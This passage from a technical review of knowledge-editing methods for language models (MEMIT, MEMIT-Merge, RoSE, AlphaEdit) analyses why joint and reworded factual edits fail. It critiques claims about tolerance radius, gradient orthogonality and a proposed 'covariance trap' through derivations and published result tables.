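| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.9 | 23.3 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 1.7 | 17% |

The fall is large in both models, but the absolute values can't be compared between them because $R$ depends on how large a model's internal vectors are.

$R$ also differs from the distance to the nearest value that fails. In 3,584 dimensions, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically about a sixtieth of its length, so noise of length 23.3 moves the value by about 0.4 in the direction that would harm the fact most. A disturbance aimed in that direction could break the edit even if its length were a small fraction of $R$.

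Because the threshold is 0.9, the radius depends on the model's confidence as well as its stability. If the model assigns the right team a probability of 0.85, the radius is zero, even if no moderate disturbance would change the answer. Joint values may score lower partly because they make the model less confident in each fact.

The radius for isolated edits may also be a poor standard. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is large because the model overfits to the single edit and tends to produce the new object whenever the subject comes up. An editor can push a value very far towards "Lakers" when no other prompt about James has to work. A joint value can't go that far, since the model must also name a country when asked about his citizenship. Editing several facts jointly therefore reduces the radius somewhat, whatever the angle between the gradients.

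### Whether right angles shrink the solution region

Liu and colleagues explain the fall in $R$ geometrically. Each fact has a set of values that satisfy it, and a joint value must lie where all the sets overlap. They claim that orthogonal gradients make this overlap extremely small.

A linear example allows us to check the claim. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be unit vectors in the directions that improve the two facts, with cosine $c$, and suppose that each fact needs its score to rise by 1. The shortest change $\delta$ with $h_1^\top\delta = h_2^\top\delta = 1$ is

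$$\delta = \frac{h_1+h_2}{1+c}, \qquad \|\delta\| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}$$

One fact alone would need a change of length 1. The table gives the length needed for two facts and the share of all directions that improve both. The last column shows how far both scores can exceed the requirement with a change of length at most 3. The score for a single fact could exceed it by 2.

| Cosine | Shortest change | Directions that improve both | Margin with length 3 |
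|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 40% | 1.85 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 25% | 1.12 |
| −0.8 | 3.16 | 10% | None |

Two facts are somewhat harder to satisfy together when their gradients are orthogonal than when they are aligned, but far easier than when they are opposed. Two exact equations in a space of 3,584 dimensions leave a 3,582-dimensional set of solutions unless the two gradient directions are parallel.

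The claim is right in one sense if each fact's score must stay within a narrow range. Each range forms a band in the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and two bands of equal width cross in a rhombus, whose area is smallest when they meet at right angles. At a cosine of 0.8 or −0.8, the area is 1.67 times as large as at right angles. But the largest circle that fits inside the rhombus has the same radius at every angle, because it depends only on the width of the bands. An edit also succeeds at any probability above 0.9, so the range of acceptable scores is much wider than a narrow band.

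A limit on the length of the change gives a better argument for the claim. With $n$ facts whose directions all have cosine $c$ with one another, a change of length $L$ can raise every score by

$$L\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

For four orthogonal facts this is $L/2$. With $L = 3$, the margin falls from 2 for one fact to 0.5 for four, the same fourfold fall as in Qwen. With $L = 2.5$, it falls from 1.5 to 0.25, the same sixfold fall as in Llama. These lengths are chosen to fit, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible. Liu and colleagues' setup has something like a length limit, because they optimise each value for 35 steps with a weight decay of 0.5, which penalises long changes.

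On this account, the radius shrinks because several facts have to share a change of limited length. It would shrink less if the facts' gradients were aligned rather than orthogonal, and more if they were opposed. Weakening the penalty on long changes should then restore part of the radius, even though the gradients would be just as orthogonal at the start.

### Gradients at the start and at the end

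Liu and colleagues do not state at which optimisation step they computed the gradients. The step matters because they measure $R$ at the final value, where the gradients can be very different from those at the start.

If a joint value minimises only the sum of two losses, the two gradients add up to zero at that value. Unless both are zero, they point in opposite directions and have a conflict score of 2. *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling* (2025) makes the same argument for a weighted sum of any two losses. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) gives a similar condition for larger numbers of losses. At a point where no loss can improve without another getting worse, some weighted average of the gradients is zero. If four gradients of equal length add up to zero, the average cosine between pairs is −1/3 and the average conflict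 score is 1.33.

All of the reported averages are below 1, so the gradients probably don't come from an optimum of this kind. They may come from the start of the optimisation, before the value has moved, or from the end, if regularisation holds the value in place. In the latter case, the facts' gradients only have to balance the penalties from weight decay and from a term that keeps the model's other predictions about the subject stable. The value may also satisfy every fact almost perfectly, in which case all the gradients are close to zero and their directions matter little in practice.

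If the gradients come from the start, they describe the region around the original value, while $R$ describes the region around the edited one. Even gradients from the end would say little about $R$. Random noise is as likely to point along a gradient as against it, so the first-order effect averages out. What remains on average is an increase in the loss of

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2d}\,\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

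where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ adds up the fact's curvature over all directions. A fact's radius should thus depend mainly on its confidence at the edited value and on this curvature. The angle between its gradient and another fact's gradient does not appear in the formula.

No reported test varies orthogonality itself. Comparing isolated with joint edits changes the number of facts, which also changes the confidence in each fact and the effect of the penalties. Liu and colleagues' editor, RoSE, averages gradients over several wordings of each fact. This raised $R$ in Qwen only to about 27, and they don't report whether it changed the angles between relations.

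A direct test would edit two facts at a time, using pairs with a range of gradient cosines. Pairs with the same object might have high cosines. The editor would optimise each pair until both answers reached the same probability, so that differences in confidence could not affect the result. If orthogonality causes the fragility, $R$ should fall as the cosine drops towards zero. Measuring the gradients at the start and end of optimisation would also show which cosine, if either, predicts $R$.

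### Gradient similarity and ripple effects

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, used the same cosine to predict ripple effects, the changes that an edit causes, or should cause, in other facts. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, for example, the model should also say that he speaks Arabic. Before the edit, they computed the cosine between the gradients of the original fact and a related fact, which they call GradSim. They then edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and checked whether the related answers changed as they should.

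GradSim correlated strongly with success, at up to 0.85. But high similarity did not always help. The gradients for "is a citizen of" and "is not a citizen of" were very similar, and the edited models answered "Syria" to both. When the question was about DiCaprio's language, GradSim was also higher for the wrong answer "Syria" than for "Arabic", which matches the models' tendency to repeat the edited object. When the researchers edited a bilingual model in one language and asked in the other, GradSim was close to zero and few edits carried over. Given the gradient identity, one possible reason is that a subject's keys can overlap very little between languages, as Verma and colleagues found.

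In these results, low similarity means that a fact fails to follow an edit. That would be desirable for James's team and citizenship, since editing one should not change the other. The results don't show that low similarity also protects a fact from damage. Qin and colleagues tested two groups of facts that should have stayed the same, one of which covers other relations of the edited subject, and found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in these facts' log-probability. We would expect this if the damage comes from large steps, because the cosine captures only first-order effects. But a missing correlation is weak evidence for any particular cause, and Qin and colleagues stress that even their positive results don't establish causation.

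Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared GradSim with a simpler measure, the cosine between two facts' hidden states at the subject's last token, taken from the last layer that editors usually change. For each of three models, they sampled 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited one. The table shows, for two of the five editors, how well each measure ranked the pairs by how much the unedited answer's log-probability changed.

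| Model | Editor | GradSim | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 0.47 | 0.77 |

Hidden-state similarity did better for all five editors. It is closely related to key similarity, because the model computes keys from hidden states at the same token. The result therefore fits the equations, in which the keys determine how far another fact's output moves and the value gradients determine only whether a small move helps or hurts. Baser and colleagues measured the size of the change regardless of its direction, which favours measures based on keys or hidden states.

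The correlations are probably higher than for randomly chosen pairs, because these pairs were chosen to cover a wide range of effects. The measure also can't rank facts about one subject when the subject's name comes first in the prompt, because their similarity is then always 1.

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured key similarity and gradient similarity separately. They edited GPT-J with five methods. On average, the edits correctly changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and damaged 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. They then divided the edits into three equal groups by key similarity, and again by gradient similarity.

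For most methods, more of the desired changes occurred when gradients were more similar, but gradient similarity was more weakly linked to damage. The results for key similarity match the pattern that key collision would produce. Damage rose with key similarity. The facts that should change had the best results at moderate key similarity, but very similar keys could worsen those results if the facts needed different values.

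As Huang and colleagues point out, these are correlations across naturally occurring facts. The two measures are also not independent. Huang and colleagues computed gradients for the edited layer's parameters, so by the identity, key similarity is a factor in gradient similarity (exactly, if only one token contributes). Comparing facts with equal key similarity but different value gradients would separate the two better, and facts about one subject would be ideal for this.

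The two measures may not capture everything that makes a fact vulnerable. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, then tested them on facts up to five links away. The models were more likely to start getting a fact wrong if many other facts had the same object. Name similarity explained little of the damage, with a correlation of only 0.05 over about 139,000 pairs.

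Zhang and colleagues did not report gradient similarity, but Katz and colleagues' analysis suggests that facts with the same object may have partly aligned value gradients, because they have the same target embedding. Training a model to stop answering "Paris" to one question could then lower the probability of "Paris" as the answer to many others. If so, an edit could harm other facts through aligned gradients as well as through large orthogonal steps.

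## Whether the covariance matrix makes edits fail under rewording

Liu and colleagues attribute failed edits partly to a joint value's small tolerance radius and partly to $C$, the covariance matrix in the update rule. Rewording a request for an edited fact slightly changes the subject's key. They argue that $C$ magnifies this change until the edited layer's output moves outside this radius, and they call this the covariance trap.

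Their measurements show larger output changes with $C$ than with the identity matrix. But their derivation contains an error, and in a cleaner comparison on another kind of model, edits survived rewording better with $C$ than without it.

### Facts that instructions fail to retrieve

Liu and colleagues used MEMIT-Merge to edit several S2RKE facts per subject into Qwen2.5-7B. When they tested the model with the statements used for editing, 99.2% of the edits succeeded. They then had another language model turn the statements into questions, and wrapped each question in an instruction to answer in a few words. Success fell to 75.5%, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was 75.1%. They call this a collapse, although about three quarters of the answers were still right. (The unedited Qwen model already gave 26.0% of the target answers.)

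One of their examples is Imo State in Nigeria. The edits moved it to Merthyr Tydfil in Wales, made Metz its capital, and gave it a longitude of 17 and a latitude of 48. When an instruction asked where Imo State was, the edited model placed it in Poland's Silesian Voivodeship. This is neither the true answer nor the edited one, but Silesia is much closer than Wales to the edited coordinates, which lie near Bratislava. The other edits may therefore have influenced the answer.

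### Deviation and tolerance

Let $k_o$ be the subject's key in the edited wording and $\tilde k$ its key in a new wording. The activation deviation is the distance that the edit's contribution to the output moves between the two:

$$D = \|\Delta W\,\tilde k - \Delta W\,k_o\| = \|\Delta W\,\delta\|, \qquad \delta = \tilde k - k_o$$

Liu and colleagues predict that a fact survives rewording if $D$ is no larger than $R$, where $R$ is how far the value can be randomly disturbed before the model stops reliably stating the fact. They measured $D$ for questions and instructions, first with the usual update rule and then with the identity matrix in place of $C$.

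| Model | $R$ for joint values | $D$ with $C$ | $D$ with the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 26.1 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The swap lowers $D$ by a third in Qwen, which brings it below $R$. In Llama, the swap lowers $D$ by only 15%, and $D$ still exceeds $R$. By the paper's criterion, the average edit in Llama should fail with either matrix.

The criterion also fits the success rates poorly. With $C$, the average $D$ exceeds the average $R$ by 12% in Qwen and by 53% in Llama, yet the two models answered almost the same share of instructed queries correctly, and most edits succeeded in both. Individual edits may still follow the rule, since averages can hide variation. Checking this would require comparing $D$ with $R$ for each edit and seeing whether the edits that fail are the ones where $D$ is larger, but Liu and colleagues report only averages.

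### An error in the derivation

The argument that $C$ must amplify $\delta$ starts from the full expression for the deviation:

$$D = \left\|(V-WK)\,K^\top\left(C+KK^\top\right)^{-1}\delta\right\|$$

Liu and colleagues assume that $K^\top C^{-1}\delta$ is close to zero. They reason that differences in wording have little to do with the subject's identity, and that unrelated directions are almost orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. Under this assumption, $(C+KK^\top)^{-1}\delta$ simplifies to $C^{-1}\delta$. They then approximate $D$ by the length of $C^{-1}\delta$. Since $C^{-1}$ is very large in directions where ordinary keys hardly vary, they conclude that $D$ is large too.

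The last step leaves out the factor $(V-WK)K^\top$. Without it, the result is not even the right kind of vector: in Qwen2.5-7B, $C^{-1}\delta$ has 18,944 entries, while $D$ is the length of an output vector with 3,584. Putting the factor back gives

$$D \approx \left\|(V-WK)\,K^\top C^{-1}\delta\right\|$$

which contains the very product they assumed to be near zero. The assumption would therefore make $D$ vanish as well. The exact expression has the same property:

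$$\Delta W\,\delta = (V-WK)\left(I+K^\top C^{-1}K\right)^{-1}K^\top C^{-1}\delta$$

The assumption also conflicts with measurements. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the whitened overlap between edited and reworded keys in Llama-2, scaled so that the original key scores 1. If $K^\top C^{-1}\delta$ were zero, every reworded key would also score 1. Instead, the overlap was between 0.2 and 0.9 after adding 512 tokens of unrelated text, and mostly below 0.4 after rephrasing the subject's name, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia".

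### What the deviation depends on

For a single key $k$ with residual $r$, the deviation has a simple exact form. Let $M$ be the inverse of the matrix that protects old knowledge, so that $M = C^{-1}$ in the usual rule (with $\lambda$ absorbed into $C$) and $M = I$ after the swap. Then

$$D = \|r\|\,\frac{|k^\top M\delta|}{1+k^\top Mk}$$

The change in output always points along $r$ or directly against it. Rewording therefore makes the edit stronger or weaker but does not push the output in a new direction. The strength of the edit under the new wording, relative to the old one, is

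$$\frac{k^\top M\tilde k}{k^\top Mk}$$

When $M = C^{-1}$, this is the interference coefficient again. It should be near 0 between facts that should stay separate, but near 1 between two wordings of one fact.

Comparing $D$ with $R$ is therefore misleading, even though both are lengths in the same space. $R$ comes from random noise, very little of which lies along $r$ or any other single direction, whereas in the one-key case a deviation of 26.1 lies entirely along $r$. It would be more informative to scale the edit down until the model stops stating each fact, and compare that scale with the share of the edit that reaches the reworded prompt.

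The formula is only approximate for real edits because MEMIT averages the edited key over random prefixes, so that key is not exactly $k_o$, and because prompts that put the relation before the subject have different keys.

An invented example shows how much the direction of $\delta$ matters. Let $k = (1, 0.2)$ and let $C$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, so that ordinary keys are typically ten times as large in the first direction as in the second. The table gives $D$ as a multiple of $\|r\|$ for two shifts. The last column replaces $C$ with 0.208 times the identity, which writes the edit at the same strength.

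| Shift $\delta$ | With $C$ | With the identity | With a scaled identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.1) | 0.34 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.080 |

Using $C$ instead of the identity makes $D$ ten times as large for the first shift and about a third as large for the second. Thus $C$ amplifies shifts in directions where ordinary keys vary little and dampens those in directions where they vary a lot.

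A large $D$ is not always harmful. With $C$, the original key receives 83% of the residual. The first shift raises this to 118%, which is unlikely to make the model forget the fact, and the opposite shift, (−0.05, −0.1), lowers it to 49%. With the identity matrix, the original key receives only 51%, and the opposite shift lowers this to 48%. After the opposite shift, the reworded prompt therefore receives about as much of the edit with either matrix, although $D$ is ten times as large with $C$.

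### Which way rewording moves a key

A valid argument for the trap is possible if rewording is equally likely to move a key in any direction, which Liu and colleagues also assume. Under ROME's rule, the typical size of $D$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{\|C^{-1}k\|}{k^\top C^{-1}k} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\|k\|}$$

The right-hand side is the value for the identity matrix. The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, so with shifts of this kind $C$ never does better than the identity. In the example above, the left side is 4.0 and the right side is 0.98.

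The result changes if the shifts favour some directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that ROME's update adds the least possible variance to the layer's output when keys have covariance $C$. The same reasoning applies to rewording if we replace ordinary keys with shifts, so the matrix that keeps $D$ smallest on average is the second moment of the shifts, $\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$. The identity is therefore best if shifts have no preferred direction, and $C$ is best if rewording moves keys in the same directions in which ordinary keys vary.

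Both are somewhat plausible. Ordinary keys vary partly because the same names occur in different contexts, so $C$ should already include some of the variation that rewording causes. But Liu and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia, which contains few instructions to a chatbot. A direction that distinguishes chat prompts from encyclopedia sentences could have little variance in Wikipedia text, and $C^{-1}$ would then amplify it. In that case, estimating $C$ from text that includes instructions should reduce $D$ without removing the protection for other knowledge.

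The shifts themselves are not small. Liu and colleagues describe them as minimal because keys for different wordings have cosines of 0.88 to 0.92 in Qwen. For two keys of equal length with cosine $c$, however,

$$\|\delta\| = \|k\|\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

so these cosines correspond to shifts of 40% to 49% of the key's length. In Llama, where the cosines go down to about 0.84, the shift can reach 57%. Part of the reason may be that a question such as "Where is Imo State located?" puts words before the name that hint at the relation, so the key contains some of that information.

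Shifts of this size probably have preferred directions. In a space of 18,944 dimensions, a shift in a random direction would change the key's component along its original direction by only 0.3% to 0.4% of the key's length. By the one-key formula, a deviation of 17.4 with the identity matrix would then require a residual about 5,000 long. Liu and colleagues do not report residual lengths, but this seems far too long, given that the value for a single fact tolerates random noise only up to length 92.9.

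If the original and reworded prompts have keys of equal length, using the identity matrix gives the reworded prompt a share of the edit equal to the cosine between the keys, or 88% to 92% of what the original prompt receives. If swapping the matrices affected $D$ only through this share, the 1.5 times larger deviation with $C$ would mean a share of roughly 82% to 88%. Losing 12% to 18% of the edit could make it fail under rewording if it barely worked on the original prompt, but would not obviously do so if it worked by a wide margin.

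### Why edits to a single fact usually survive

If $C$ amplifies the deviation caused by rewording, edits to isolated facts should also fail under rewording, because MEMIT uses the same $C$ for them. Liu and colleagues argue that an isolated edit has a tolerance radius large enough (92.9 in Qwen and 10.2 in Llama) to contain even the amplified deviation. They consider this robustness a side effect of overfitting to the single fact.

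Yan and colleagues point out that an edit leaves the old fact in place and adds a competing value on top of it. They show that the edit works on a reworded prompt only if the share of it that reaches the prompt, multiplied by the value's pull towards the new answer, overcomes the old answer's lead. So an edit with four times the necessary pull could lose up to three quarters of its strength and still work. A joint value usually has less pull to spare because it must also serve the subject's other facts.

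They also tested isolated edits to Llama-2 on 400 CounterFact facts, counting an edit as successful only if the new object was the model's top answer.

| Query | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Original prompt with long unrelated text | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Paraphrased prompt | 63.8% | 71.9% |
| Rephrased subject | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Subject with its tokens shuffled | 13.0% | 30.0% |

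Isolated edits can evidently lose much of their strength and still work. With long unrelated text the overlap dropped as low as 0.2, yet ROME still succeeded about 90% of the time. But isolated edits do not escape the problem. ROME failed on more than a third of the paraphrased prompts, with no second fact about the subject to compete with the first. (The last row is an artificial test, since a shuffled name no longer means the same thing.)

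Failures also become more common at layers where rewording changes the subject's key more. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, made single ROME edits to GPT-J at various depths. The average cosine similarity between the subject's key in an original prompt and its key in a rephrased one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. When they moved the edit from layer 5 to layer 20, accuracy on rephrased questions fell from 92.5% to 31.7% for one set of facts and from 79.7% to 28.1% for another.

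He et al. attribute part of this decline to drift in the keys. Depth may also matter because, by layer 20, the model may already have extracted the information it uses from the subject's token. The results from He et al. and Yan et al. show that shifts in the key matter, but not whether $C$ makes the effect of those shifts worse, because both teams kept $C$ in the update rule.

### Testing the rule without C

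MEMIT protects old knowledge with the matrix $\lambda C$, where $\lambda$ is usually about 15,000. Replacing $C$ with the identity changes both the shape of this matrix and its overall strength. The strength affects $D$ because it determines how much of the edit each layer writes.

A rough estimate suggests that this could matter. For an average key in Qwen2.5-7B, $k^\top(\lambda C)^{-1}k$ is about 1.3, so a layer would write 56% of its target change. If the identity replaces $\lambda C$, this expression becomes the key's squared length. Liu and colleagues do not report key lengths, but Dong and colleagues found that keys for different people were about 26 apart in a smaller Qwen model. If those keys were nearly orthogonal, their squared length was about 340, and a layer using the identity would write almost all of its target change.

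If the same holds in the larger model, the last of the five edited layers would write 20% of the total change with the identity and 25% with $C$, because more of the change remains to be written at that point with $C$. If $D$ reflects only the last layer's update, this alone would make it 1.25 times as large with $C$. The measured factor is 1.5. Multiplying the identity by a constant that gives a lone edit the same strength as with $C$ would control for this.

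ROME avoids the problem because multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change the edit. Guo and colleagues used ROME's rule to make single CounterFact edits in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words, and varied only the matrix.

| Matrix | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | Unrelated prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 97.2% | 59.6% | 70.9% | 83.4% |
| $C$ from ordinary text | 97.2% | 65.3% | 72.9% | 88.0% |
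| $C$ from partly masked text | 98.1% | 67.9% | 73.7% | 89.9% |

Removing $C$ made the edits less robust to paraphrase, the opposite of what the covariance trap predicts. It also did more damage to other knowledge. Results were best when $C$ was estimated on partly masked text, the kind of input this model receives when it generates answers. This supports estimating $C$ on text similar to the queries.

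The experiment differs from Liu and colleagues' in several ways that could matter. LLaDA's keys already contain the relation, the edits change one fact at a time, and CounterFact's paraphrases are not chat instructions. Guo and colleagues also averaged the edited key over many versions of the prompt, which probably removed some of the wording-specific components that $C$ might otherwise have amplified. The result therefore doesn't rule out a covariance trap for joint edits in Qwen, but it shows that $C$ doesn't always make edits more fragile.

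Guo and colleagues also measured how much of an edit reaches a paraphrase, using the same ratio as the interference coefficient. In LLaDA, the share was 61% to 62% for paraphrases, compared with 3% for prompts about other subjects. When they fitted the value to many versions of the prompt, the share stayed the same but the edit's effect on paraphrases more than doubled, so the effect depends on more than the share that reaches them.

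This may also explain some of the failures in Qwen. MEMIT-Merge fits the joint value to statements, so the value might not produce the right answer in an instruction even if the edited weights produced it in full. This could be tested by inserting the full value at the subject's last token in the instructed prompt, without editing the weights. If the model still gave the wrong answer, neither $D$ nor $C$ could be the cause.

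Edits can fail under rewording even when $C$ plays no part in addressing them. In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) built an editor that gives each edit a learned gate, which uses the layer's input to determine whether the edit should apply. They trained the gates on paraphrases of each fact and on prompts about the same subject with other relations. After 839 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, the average gate value was 0.860 for original requests but only 0.057 for rephrasings. Across three models and three benchmarks, the edited models answered only 22% to 47% of rephrased requests correctly. These gates have thresholds that MEMIT's linear update lacks, so MEMIT's failures may have a different cause. Still, a failure under rewording is not in itself evidence of a covariance trap.

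### Whether AlphaEdit has the same problem

Liu and colleagues extend their criticism to AlphaEdit, which uses a projection $P$ onto directions where ordinary keys have almost no variance. They accept that a projection can't amplify a shift the way $C^{-1}$ can, since it keeps some directions unchanged and removes the others. But they object that any part of a shift that lies in the directions $P$ keeps still reaches the output.

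This objection doesn't fit with their claim that a new subject's key already lies in those directions, which would mean that $Pk \approx k$. For a single key, AlphaEdit's deviation is

$$D = \|r\|\,\frac{|k^\top P\delta|}{1+k^\top Pk}$$

If $Pk = k$, this becomes the formula for the identity matrix, and AlphaEdit would be as robust to rewording as the rule that Liu and colleagues recommend. If AlphaEdit's deviation is larger for the same residual, $P$ must be removing part of the key.

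Removing part of the key could make an edit fragile, but this would not be visible from $D$ alone. In the example with $k = (1, 0.2)$, suppose $P$ keeps only the second direction. The edit then writes only 4% of the residual for the original key, and the shift (0.05, 0.1) gives a deviation of $0.019\|r\|$, the smallest of any matrix in the example for that shift. But that deviation is half of what the edit wrote, compared with 41% for $C$ and 7% for the identity. Comparing editors fairly requires dividing $D$ by the size of the change each one makes for the original prompt.

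## Repairs as tests of the proposed causes

Researchers have built several editors to reduce this interference. If an editor removes one suspected cause, changes nothing else, and succeeds where MEMIT failed, that cause was probably real. Most of these editors change several things at once, so their ablations, which switch off one component at a time, are often better evidence than their overall scores.

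### One value for all facts about a subject

MEMIT-Merge, which Dong and colleagues built after their John Smith experiments, comes closest to changing only one thing. It groups the facts in a batch by subject and optimises one value for each group, instead of one for each fact. For a group of $n$ facts with prompts $p_i$ and new objects $o_i$, the shared value is the vector $z$ that makes the new objects most probable overall:

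$$v = \arg\max_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_z[o_i \mid p_i]$$

The keys and the update rule stay the same, but the matrix no longer has to turn one input into several different outputs. The table shows the share of 100 facts about John Smith that each method stored in a single batch.

| Model | Edited prompt, MEMIT | Edited prompt, MEMIT-Merge | Paraphrase, MEMIT | Paraphrase, MEMIT-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
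| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| GPT-J | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Success on the edited prompts roughly doubled. If a model can score about 0.23 without learning anything, as the lowest scores in this experiment suggest, the number of facts it learned grew by a factor of three to seven. When every fact was about a different person, each group contained one fact and the two methods did equally well.

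MEMIT and MEMIT-Merge both leave the model with one vector at "John Smith". MEMIT's vector is close to the average of 100 separately optimised values, while MEMIT-Merge optimises one vector for all the facts. A shared key therefore does much less harm when its value is optimised for all the facts together, which supports the key-collision account.

Dong and colleagues report in their abstract that MEMIT-Merge stays above 90% where MEMIT drops to around 50%. Those figures must come from batches much smaller than 100 facts, since MEMIT is already below 50% with ten facts about John Smith. Even within one model, success depends heavily on the number of facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT-Merge stored 99.2% of S2RKE edits, typically made about four at a time, but only 67% of the 100 facts about John Smith. Success with 100 facts also varied by model, from 51% in GPT-J to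 71% in Llama-3-8B.

Averaging in the matrix can't explain the facts that MEMIT-Merge still fails to store, because all the edits to John Smith now have the same target. The joint value probably doesn't make the model produce those facts. By the linear approximation used earlier for gradients, each of 100 facts with orthogonal gradients would get 10% of the improvement it could get alone. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.05, which is within the range measured in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rises to 24%. Inserting the joint value without editing any weights would show how many of the 100 facts the model can produce from it.

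Joint values also generalize less well to new wordings. Of the John Smith facts that MEMIT-Merge stored, 60 to 70% also passed the paraphrase test, compared with 80 to 90% when the facts were about different people. The paraphrases put the relation before the name, which changes the key, so either the value or the key could cause this drop.

In GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, MEMIT-Merge stored about as many John Smith facts as fine-tuning did, without fine-tuning's heavy damage to unrelated facts.

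### Several wordings and no covariance matrix

Liu and colleagues' editor, RoSE, changes MEMIT-Merge in two ways, one for each cause they propose. It replaces $C$ with the identity matrix, to stop the supposed covariance trap. It also optimises the joint value on eight wordings of each fact instead of one, to make the value robust to larger disturbances.

They edited S2RKE facts and then asked about them in the form of instructions. The table gives the percentage of target answers.

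| Model | Measure | Unedited | MEMIT | MEMIT-Merge | RoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Efficacy | 26.0 | 50.5 | 75.5 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Paraphrase | 38.7 | 44.7 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Efficacy | 22.4 | 35.9 | 75.1 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Paraphrase | 41.2 | 44.4 | 58.5 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Efficacy | 26.5 | 48.5 | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Paraphrase | 36.9 | 42.0 | 51.6 | 62.1 |

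RoSE removed nearly half of MEMIT-Merge's failures in the two smaller models and about a third in the 14-billion-parameter one, and it lowered locality by at most half a point. But switching from MEMIT to MEMIT-Merge raised efficacy by 25 to 39 points, while switching from MEMIT-Merge to RoSE raised it by 8 to 12. Conflicting values were therefore the bigger problem, even for questions in a new format.

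On Qwen2.5-7B, RoSE scored 98.9% and MEMIT-Merge 99.2% on the statements used for editing, so both had little room to improve. RoSE did better on reworded statements, scoring 60.6% against 55.6% for MEMIT-Merge.

### Whether the extra wordings explain the gain

RoSE combines gradients in two steps. For each relation $r_i$, it averages the gradients from eight wordings, then it uses these averages to optimise the value. Liu and colleagues argue that this hierarchy stabilises each relation before combining it with the others, and so enlarges the region of values that suit all the facts.

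Suppose the editor adds up the averages and recomputes them at every step. Differentiation is linear, so

$$\sum_i \frac18\sum_{p} \nabla_v L(p,o_i) \;=\; \nabla_v\left[\frac18\sum_i\sum_p L(p,o_i)\right]$$

where $L(p,o_i)$ is the loss for stating object $o_i$ after wording $p$. The right-hand side is the gradient of one ordinary loss over all the prompts. The hierarchy therefore makes no difference to the optimisation as long as each relation has the same number of wordings. With unequal numbers, it would only change how much weight each relation gets.

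RoSE's optimisation thus amounts to MEMIT-Merge with more varied training prompts. ROME and MEMIT already do something similar when they average the loss over random prefixes. RoSE's eight wordings cover different linguistic forms, so they probably include questions, whereas MEMIT-Merge's prompts are statements. Some of RoSE's advantage on instructed questions may therefore come from training on prompts that are more like the test prompts.

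The tolerance radius stayed above 27 and hardly changed as the number of wordings rose from two to ten. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the hierarchy matters more than the number of samples. Since the hierarchy has no effect of its own, a simpler reading is that a second wording is enough to produce the small increase from 23.3.

RoSE's pseudocode also collects the subject's keys across prompts. If these include the keys for all eight wordings, the update directly fits the matrix to reworded keys. That would help on new wordings even if the value were no more robust.

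The ablation tests the extra wordings and the identity matrix separately. Removing either one lowered efficacy and paraphrase scores, but both reduced versions still beat MEMIT-Merge. The extra wordings therefore help even when $C$ is kept, and replacing $C$ with the identity matrix helps even with a single wording. The second result is the best evidence for the covariance trap, because the two editors being compared differ only in the matrix.

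But swapping in the identity matrix probably also strengthens the edit. By the same rough estimate as before, MEMIT-Merge would write about 80% of a joint change over Qwen2.5-7B's five edited layers if it uses one key per subject, or about 95% if it counts the key once for each of four facts. With the identity matrix, it would write almost all of the change. A change up to a quarter stronger could make marginal edits succeed, regardless of how the swap affects the difference between wordings.

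Liu and colleagues also built a harder test, LoCoMo-Edit, from seven long conversations in an existing dataset. They turned remarks about the speakers into statements, edited these into a model five to ten at a time, and asked 893 questions about them. The score, F1, measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Model | Unedited | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | MEMIT-Merge | RoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
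| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 15.9 | 21.9 |
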